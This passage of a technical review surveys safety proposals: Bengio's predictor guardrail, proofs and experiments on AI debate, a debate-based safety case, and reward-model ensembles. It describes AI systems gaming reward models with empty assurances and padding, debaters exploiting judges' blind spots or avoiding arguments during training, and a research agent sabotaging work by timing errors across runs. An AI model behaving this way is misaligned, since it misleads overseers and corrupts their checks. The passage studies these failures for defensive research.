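The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. The posterior could underestimate a hazard because, for example, the dataset contains too little information about a new technology. A predictor that copies the posterior perfectly would then have zero loss and might count as safe. The paper doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or address whether the data are good enough to identify the relevant dangers.

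Hostile hypotheses could also dominate the posterior, as in Christiano's argument about simplicity priors. Bengio and colleagues reply that users could detect this by asking the predictor to explain its data. They add that a posterior that includes a malicious agent would predict harm from that agent, so the guardrail would become stricter.

This reply works well for a saboteur in our own world, whose plans the posterior would be used to predict. It is less convincing for Christiano's attackers, who could make their hypothesis predict "no harm" for exactly the action they want the guardrail to approve. Suppose hostile hypotheses have 99% of the weight and assign a 0.1% risk of harm, while the honest ones assign 60%. The posterior's estimate is then 0.7%, and a predictor that reports it is honest in the paper's sense. Using the highest estimate among the plausible hypotheses, as in the earlier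 bound on harm, would block the action if an honest hypothesis were still among them.

The paper also suggests that mechanisms that could support a difficult harmful plan should make up a small part of a broad prior. But under a simplicity prior, a few short hostile hypotheses could outweigh a vast number of honest ones. The paper also requires every future event to follow a mechanism that was already at work in the past. This may help more, since it rules out laws of physics that change in 2040, but it might not rule out agents who have always followed the policy of predicting truthfully until a lie would serve them.

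### Unfinished parts and possible tests

The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no algorithm that meets them. This gap is important because the accuracy of the posterior depends on recording claims as claims. If the process stored a company's press release as a measurement, the predictor would treat it as a fact to explain rather than a statement that might be false.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the predictor. They leave out deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

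*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises an earlier version of the proposal. It objects that a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building an agent, and that training on human text again produces a model that can play malicious characters. The guardrail and contextualisation are meant to deal with these problems. The critique also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replies that simple assumptions help a lot, such as that causes generally precede effects, and the 2026 paper builds this assumption into its causal models.

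Experiments could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare more easily than confirm it. Researchers could sample predictors from a narrow loss band and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is large. But if they examined 10,000 at random and found none, the true share could still be about 1 in 3,000, far more than 10^−100. Bengio and colleagues also propose checking whether anything visible to the training algorithm, such as the size of its updates, helps identify dangerous predictors within a band. If it does, C_bad may be large.

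*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. LawZero also plans to fine-tune existing models, which would give quicker evidence about honesty but lose the mathematical guarantees. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system was still being built in November 2026.

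## Proofs about debate between two AI systems

In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and nobody has to find a trustworthy predictor. Training rewards each system only for beating the other, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. This can help the judge rule on questions too hard to answer alone.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, though a full comparison would also cover beaches and temperatures. If both debaters always choose their strongest arguments, the winner would also win the full comparison.

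### What the theorem proves

Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion. The judge can easily test one number but not a trillion. So Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob can't win.

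Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both sides play optimally, a judge with polynomial running time can decide any question in PSPACE. Polynomial means the time grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single AI system offered a proof and nobody argued back, the same judge could decide only questions in NP, which have proofs that are quick to check.

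The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss the best move. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the wrong count.
- The judge carries out the final check without error.
- The rules of the debate reduce the question to steps that the judge can check.
- One debater's gain is always the other's loss, so they have no reason to collude.

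The judge also needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a question that a circuit of simple logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. With about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 more for its claimed output and two inputs. But the result depends entirely on those 23 bits, so a judge who misreads one can pick the wrong side.

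None of these proofs requires most arguments to be sound. In practice, though, debaters have limited computing power and judges make mistakes, so debate does rely on good cases outweighing bad ones. Honest arguments have to be easier to find than false ones that nobody can refute, the judge's mistakes have to average out over many debates, and developers have to use the trained system only where no single error matters much.

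### Obfuscated arguments

Both debaters can know that an argument's conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument has a flaw, without either being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano call such an argument obfuscated. *Debate update* describes how this happened in 2020, when they had people debate physics problems.

Suppose Alice gives a 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw. Checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, and the judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a sound argument.

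The judge can't solve this by trusting steps that look almost certain. If each step is independently right with probability 0.999, a 1,000-step argument is sound only about 37% of the time. But a judge who rejects all such arguments will also reject the correct ones.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that neither debater can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. She asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. She then splits each of them the same way, using new claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

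Another of their examples uses RSA-2048, a product of two large primes that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. Alice claims that no factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since the quick test is much simpler than Alice's argument. They found it harder to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones in physics. The honest arguments were long too, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

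According to proofs about debate between two AI systems, we can trust a long argument only if the debaters could find a flaw by checking it at random. The argument could be short enough to check in full, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. For example, if a conclusion fails only when at least 10% of the steps are wrong, 29 random checks will find a wrong step in a failed argument about 95% of the time.

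### Writing out every step

One response is to require arguments short enough for a debater to check every step. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step in enough detail that a person with plenty of time could check it all. Bob goes through the steps, even if there are 1,000 of them, and names one that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial computing time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

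People disagree, so the protocol also allows for random human answers. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. Alice estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree that it is flawed is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in these estimates can add up. If Alice shifts each of 1,000 estimates by 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the final answer could change by up to 100 points. The theorem therefore requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the answer is to such shifts. If every estimate changes by at most some amount, the final probability can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers needed grows with K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human answers,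 so the theorem shows how this number grows but isn't a useful estimate of how many answers a real debate would need.

This approach loses much of debate's appeal, because Alice has to produce the whole argument in a form that people can check. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often know an answer through long experience. An explicit argument that a layperson could follow might be far too long to write down, even if the expert is right.

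### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Bob's task is easier in the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob never has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the argument into a few subclaims.
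3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, which implies a new probability for the claim they support. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, Alice gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the opposite direction, Alice loses in the same proportion.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

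Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being the false one. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice does this again in the next round, Bob's estimate is off by about 1 point, so she can earn very little this way.

The proof shows that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who, with a limited amount of extra computing, can give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth on average. That amount grows very fast with the number of subclaims per round, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The procedure that constructs Bob in the proof also needs the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find a good Bob by other means.

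An honest Alice faces a new problem, because Bob can slightly lower many probabilities. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being true, Bob can assign each step a 0.1% chance of being the single false one. Each estimate is almost right, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that the answer must not depend on tiny differences in probability. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the changes are correlated. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. But if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable results change, so ρ is only 4.

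If Alice's argument isn't stable, she may lose even when she is honest, and the protocol then rejects a true conclusion. Bob can still defeat false arguments, so instability makes debate less useful but doesn't make it accept false answers. The need for stability could rule out many mathematical proofs, which often fail if a single step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for the rest.

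Stability also makes training more efficient. If Alice hides one flaw among ten subclaims in each of three rounds, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds it about once in 1,000 debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 4³ = 64 debates.

Another theorem covers training that reaches an equilibrium, where Alice can't do noticeably better given that Bob responds well. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε now sets the target error rate. This requires that, on almost all questions, Alice can answer every subclaim and the arguments are stable. With ρ = 4, three rounds and a target accuracy of 95%, each condition may fail on at most about one question in 25,600. The guarantee is only an average, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer to any particular question.

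The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), but the proof needed the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

Barnes praised the formal work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. If the important arguments for real decisions are long and fragile, a protocol that safely rejects them doesn't help anyone make those decisions.

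There is also some evidence that training may not find the equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this game with reinforcement learning. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or stopped exchanging useful information. The result comes from one set of training runs and doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes near-optimal play.

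### Checking a robust result without an opponent

A second debater may be unnecessary when a result is robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. They instead use a single untrusted system that commits to all the human answers its result relies on, and a verifier spot-checks them.

This works if changing a small share of the answers can't change the result. If that share is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of 100 human answers, even if the result relies on a million. No such protocol can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer, so the verifier would have to check them all.

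Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless mistakes but not against a misconception that most people share.

### When the judge is wrong

The same limitation applies to repeating a debate. With random human answers, the 2023 theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves this guarantee, just as adding independent voters improves a majority vote. With 101 independent debates, the guarantee rises to about 98%.

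Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict makes a wrong answer more likely if the judge's bias gives the honest side less than a 50% chance of winning each debate, just as adding jurors does when the jury faces a trick question. If the bias cuts that chance to 40%, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right only about 2% of the time.

The theorems also treat human judgement as the standard of truth. In the caffeine example, if most people would wrongly call a sound study flawed, an honest debater has to predict that answer, and the protocol will accept it. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate could still work if human judgement were wrong on some of the questions.

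An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how a debater can exploit a judge's blind spots. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters then saw the whole image and took turns revealing three pixels each, the first arguing for the true digit and the second for a false one. When the second debater had to name its false digit in advance, the judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%.

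When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. Successful lies in debates mostly involved 8s and 9s. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 particularly easily, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater couldn't show the gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. Debate made errors rarer overall, but the liar found those that remained, and rerunning the same debate wouldn't remove them.

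### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the developer resets the data centre.

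The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 3 and 4 depend on low stakes, meaning that the largest possible loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between training updates, is small compared with the total value at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $100 and the developer retrains the agent every 1,000 decisions, a sudden change in its behaviour can cost at most $100,000 before retraining begins to correct it.

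For sabotage, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that success would take more bad actions than the agent could fit into one run. Suppose sabotage takes 100 bad actions, a run has 10,000 actions, and 0.1% of actions are bad. An average run then has 10 bad actions, too few to succeed. But over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 10,000 bad actions, and an agent that times its errors could put them all into one run. The argument therefore requires a limit on errors within each run, and retraining frequent enough to enforce it. Buhl and colleagues also warn that errors in different runs could add up if the agent found a way to coordinate across resets.

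As a further check, the developer would debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, only one in 100,000 would pass five. But a false paper that exploits a bias the judge has in every debate could pass all five as easily as one. Similarly, Buhl and colleagues write that random errors "should wash out over the course of training" but expect systematic human error to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

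Claim 1 needs exploration guarantees, because a model could avoid trying certain arguments so that training never rewards them. For instance, a debater might never use a counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have finished even though better play was still available.

One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't avoiding better arguments during training. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

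*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases are mostly attempts to justify a system after its developers have built it.

### Recent experiments with judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Human consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence.

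Many of these studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate could help just by showing the judge quotations from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters' advantage over the judge was greater ability. It also points out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't choose can make consultancy look worse than it is.

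*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post on the same project, reports better results on code, logic and mathematics. Elasky and colleagues paired strong debaters with weaker judges from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Debate beat consultancy, but only when the judge was capable enough. This fits Irving and colleagues' view that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability. The experiment tests whether debate gives a judge better information, which is a precondition for training honest systems but doesn't show that training would produce them.

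*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' beliefs before each debate, so that judges who already knew the answer didn't make debate look effective. Human judges improved with debate but not with consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.068). A developer who replaces human judges with a cheaper model therefore can't assume that debate will still improve accuracy.

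## Experiments with ensembles of reward models

Developers already replace human judges with cheaper models when they train chatbots. They train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of replies and use it to score far more replies than anyone could read. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the developers keep the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores for reinforcement learning.

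A stronger search finds more replies that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while true quality tends to rise at first and then fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Researchers pool several reward models to prevent or at least delay the fall. Besides taking the mean or the minimum of the scores, they have tried a disagreement penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the scores' variance from their mean. Suppose five reward models all give one reply a 6, and give another reply 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15. The second reply has the higher mean, 7 to 6. But its scores have a variance of 16, so with a multiplier of 0.5 its penalised score is −1, while the first reply's stays at 6. The penalty also lowers the score of any good reply that the models disagree about.

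### A large model in place of people

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a cheap way to measure true quality, so that researchers can see when it falls. They use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the training data for smaller reward models, and later grades the replies that those models score highest.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In some runs, the team also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

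Best-of-n sampling chose from up to 12,500 replies per prompt. Ensembles improved the final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. There was no over-optimisation when replies were chosen by the ensemble's minimum score or with a penalty for disagreement among its models. Choosing by the mean score did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

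Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum reward or penalising disagreement reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a KL penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

The mean apparently did worse because training on it drifted towards replies that some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only by about 20% under the disagreement penalty. An ensemble of four did noticeably better than one of three, but a fifth member added little.

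This set-up makes it easier for ensembles to work well, because random label flips don't teach a reward model to prefer any particular kind of bad reply, whereas human raters may consistently favour long or confident ones.

### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from real people and varied the ensemble members more. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully to a user, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

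The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they predicted raters' preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 Reddit summaries or helpful replies, their choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run also tended to overrate the same top choices, which models from other runs scored much lower.

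An ensemble whose members had different pretraining was therefore better protected. On the Reddit task, its best-of-n choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average individual reward model. Under reinforcement learning, true quality often fell with individual models and with ensembles that shared pretraining, but rarely with ensembles that had different pretraining.

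The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum did worse overall, although cautious rules were slightly ahead for small models on the Reddit task. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that the minimum clearly helped when labels were noisy. How much a cautious rule helps seems to depend on how noisy the members are.

The minimum and the median also require a correction that the mean doesn't. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so all its scores for that prompt can be shifted by any constant. If one member's scores are all 100 points higher than another's, the minimum never comes from the higher-scoring member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each member to give the two replies in a pair scores that add up to roughly zero.

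A larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble members, graded most results. Grading with a general-purpose language model instead showed more reward hacking. A grader trained on the same data as the members may share their errors, and will then miss some of the reward hacking.

### Flaws that every member rewards

Even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded several flaws. After training for helpfulness, about half of the replies were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed most of their numbers, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong. The ensembles' individual members rewarded the same changes.

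Eisenstein and colleagues think that the ensemble members disagree on replies close to the training data but extrapolate in the same direction far from it. For example, raters slightly preferred longer summaries, so every member could learn that longer is better. The data contained no absurdly long summaries to correct this. The members then all give such a summary a high score, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't lower its reward.

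One alternative is to penalise replies for being unusual, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n sampling, with a small penalty for replies typical of the language model and a large one for atypical replies. This could catch a flaw that every reward model scores highly, if the flaw makes the reply unusual, but it could also reject an unusually good reply.

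*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, producing one model that takes no more compute to run than any single member. In summarisation, a language model trained against this averaged model beat one trained against an ordinary reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as measured by the study's stand-in for human preferences. Averaging more members delayed the collapse in quality but didn't prevent it.

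Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights keeps what the training runs share and weakens what each run memorised from mislabelled examples. But averaging would then also keep a shared preference for long summaries. The method also works only if all the members start from the same pretrained model, so it can't use the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

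### Four evaluators and one collapse

The members of an ensemble can also be language models that were not trained as reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward came from the probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" A small model trained this way on school mathematics problems went from about 30% accuracy to over 90% without being given any correct answers, which was almost as good as training on the correct answers.

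Accuracy collapsed with much longer training. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over, and the evaluator kept approving them.

Combining the model's own judgment with those of three other models, built by different companies, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the late collapse. The reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so a single very low probability reduced it sharply. If three evaluators put "Yes" at 99% and the fourth at 0.1%, the reward is lower than if all four put it at 50%. The model therefore probably couldn't have raised its reward so far by fooling only one or two evaluators, and most of the evaluators did endorse the empty solutions.

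Showing the evaluator the true answers to some of the problems worked much better than adding three extra evaluations. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator saw 10% of the answers and declined only slightly when it saw 1%.

### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why extra opinions have this limit. Suppose four judges each make errors with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the mean has an error variance of 0.25, and the average variance among the four scores, which measures disagreement, is 0.75. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the mean's error variance is 0.925 and the disagreement is 0.075. The two variances always add up to 1, so when the judges in two panels are equally accurate, the panel that agrees more has the less reliable mean.

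Agreement could also mean that the judges are simply accurate, and only an outside check can settle which it is.

A better judge outside the panel can help reveal errors that the panel's judges share, but its own errors look exactly like shared ones. If it wrongly marks an answer down by 3 points, all the panel's judges seem to have overrated that answer by 3. Using two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this, because noise that appears in only one of them averages out when the two are compared. But when Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as checks, the two models' scores had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended slightly to rank the answers in opposite orders. On mathematics problems the correlation was 0.42.

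### Choosing the best of K

When an optimiser keeps the best-scoring of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the winner's expected overstatement is √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the mean's error and log is the natural logarithm. The proof is short:

1. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. Call this largest error M.
2. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K candidates, because it is one of the terms.
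3. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, each term is at most e^(t²v/2) on average, so the sum is at most K times that.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that M is at most (log K)/t + tv/2 on average.
5. This is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives √(2v log K).

The proof doesn't require the candidates' errors to be independent. If the judges overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount, they also inflate the winner's score by that amount, but the choice of winner doesn't change. On average, the true quality lost by choosing the wrong candidate is at most twice the bound.

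For K = 32, log K is about 3.47. The table compares four judges with one, where each judge has an error variance of 1. The last two columns are estimates that assume the candidates' true quality also follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, unrelated to the errors.

| Panel | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected overstatement | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
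| Four judges, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Four judges, independent | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| A perfect judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.07 |

Four independent judges halve the bound, but four judges with a correlation of 0.5 lower it by only about a fifth. The expected overstatement is well below the bound because the winner is usually a good candidate whose error is fairly large but seldom the largest. In simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and search, the expected overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

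The bound depends on v log K, so it also shows how many more candidates a panel can choose among than a single judge with the same bound. Four independent judges choosing among 32⁴ candidates, about a million, have the same bound as one judge choosing among 32. With a correlation of 0.5, the four judges have only 1.6 effective votes, and they reach that bound at 32^1.6 = 256 candidates.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three families amounted to about 1.5 effective votes, which corresponds to about 180 candidates. They measured the four models' errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes would make the four look more alike than they are, so the true number of effective votes could be higher.

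### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab then compared all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models. A very small language model, with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems with known answers. They tuned and calibrated the rules on 200 of the problems and tested them on the other 120.

Only about 3% of the solutions were correct, so picking one at random would solve about 4 of the 120 test problems. The plain mean of all five judges selected a correct solution for 12 problems, the single judge that had done best on the earlier problems for 9, and weighted versions of the mean for 13. None of the five alternatives clearly beat the plain mean, and the differences are small enough to be chance. For 44 of the problems, at least one solution was correct, so even the better rules missed most of the problems they could have solved.

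They also averaged over all panels of the same size to separate the effect of panel size from the effect of having a particular judge. Panels of five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Pooling had a clearer effect on inflated scores, which fell substantially.

They also tried to turn their measurements into a safety certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much quality the search could lose. They estimated the variance of the pooled error from 80 pairs of solutions. The estimate was typically 0.017, but they had to add 0.61 to it to allow for the small sample. The resulting certificate was valid but useless, because in all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size it guaranteed only that the loss would not exceed the largest loss possible. Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful certificate would take about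 100,000 pairs.

The audit covers one type of problem and one weak generator. With so few correct solutions, it could easily have missed a real difference between the rules.

### When very large errors are common

The third step of the proof fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty may then give no protection.

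Suppose a language model produces a worthless reply once in a trillion times, and the reward model gives that reply a score of a million. A new model that produces it once in 100,000 times scores 10 points higher on average, with a KL divergence from the original of less than 0.0002 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a reply that rare would score only about 7, and the same change would gain almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence while being no more useful than the original.

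If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty keeps making the model more useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for nonsense text with high scores. A model that produced the best example 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. But they think errors in practice are probably related to quality, so the guarantee of improvement may not apply.

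Heavy tails also affect the choice of rule for combining scores. When the sum of several independent heavy-tailed errors is very large, usually just one of them is responsible. The mean then fails because of a single member. The median or a cap on the scores would help in that case, but not if the members all make the same huge error.

Best-of-n sampling is less exposed, because it can only choose among replies that the original model produces. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward best-of-n sampling can reach grows only as a power of log n.

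But quality can fall even when every score follows a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a reward model that scores correct answers higher on average but gives wrong answers more widely spread scores. With few candidates, a correct answer usually wins. With many, the highest score eventually belongs to a wrong one. If the averages differ by a gap g and the standard deviations by s, this happens at roughly

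n = e^(g²/(2s²)).

For a gap of 1 and an extra spread of 0.5, the turning point is at about 7 candidates. If pooling reduced the extra spread to 0.25, the turning point would rise to about 3,000.

### Much stronger optimisers

More search also stops being useful once it has used up what the reward model learned from people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain in true quality grows roughly as

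√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is now the permitted KL divergence. They derived this from a simplified model, and it closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm of 300,000 is about 12.6, so a divergence much above 13 nats would bring more risk and no further gain. Doubling the largest possible gain would take the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

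Reinforcement learning can go far beyond best-of-n sampling with 12,500 candidates, which corresponds to a divergence of 8.4 nats. Some of the reinforcement learning runs by Coste and colleagues exceeded 100, on a somewhat different measure. To reach 150 nats, best-of-n would need more than 10^65 candidates. The bound on overstatement would then be about 17 standard deviations of the pooled error, only about three times the bound for a million candidates. But this assumes that errors of 17 standard deviations are as rare as in a normal distribution, which no one can check by sampling because a sample of a million replies would rarely include an error beyond about 5 standard deviations.

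Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that learn from the scores, but only if the evaluators' errors still average out to zero given everything the search has found. Training can easily break this condition. Once a model has learned that empty assurances raise its scores, its next solutions all contain them, and the evaluators overrate every solution.

The language models in these experiments were small, and they found the reward models' flaws by trial and error. None of them could work out in advance how an ensemble would score a response. A more capable model might much sooner find errors that all the reward models share. The gold model or the researchers might also miss some of these errors, and the experiments would then record them as improvements in quality.

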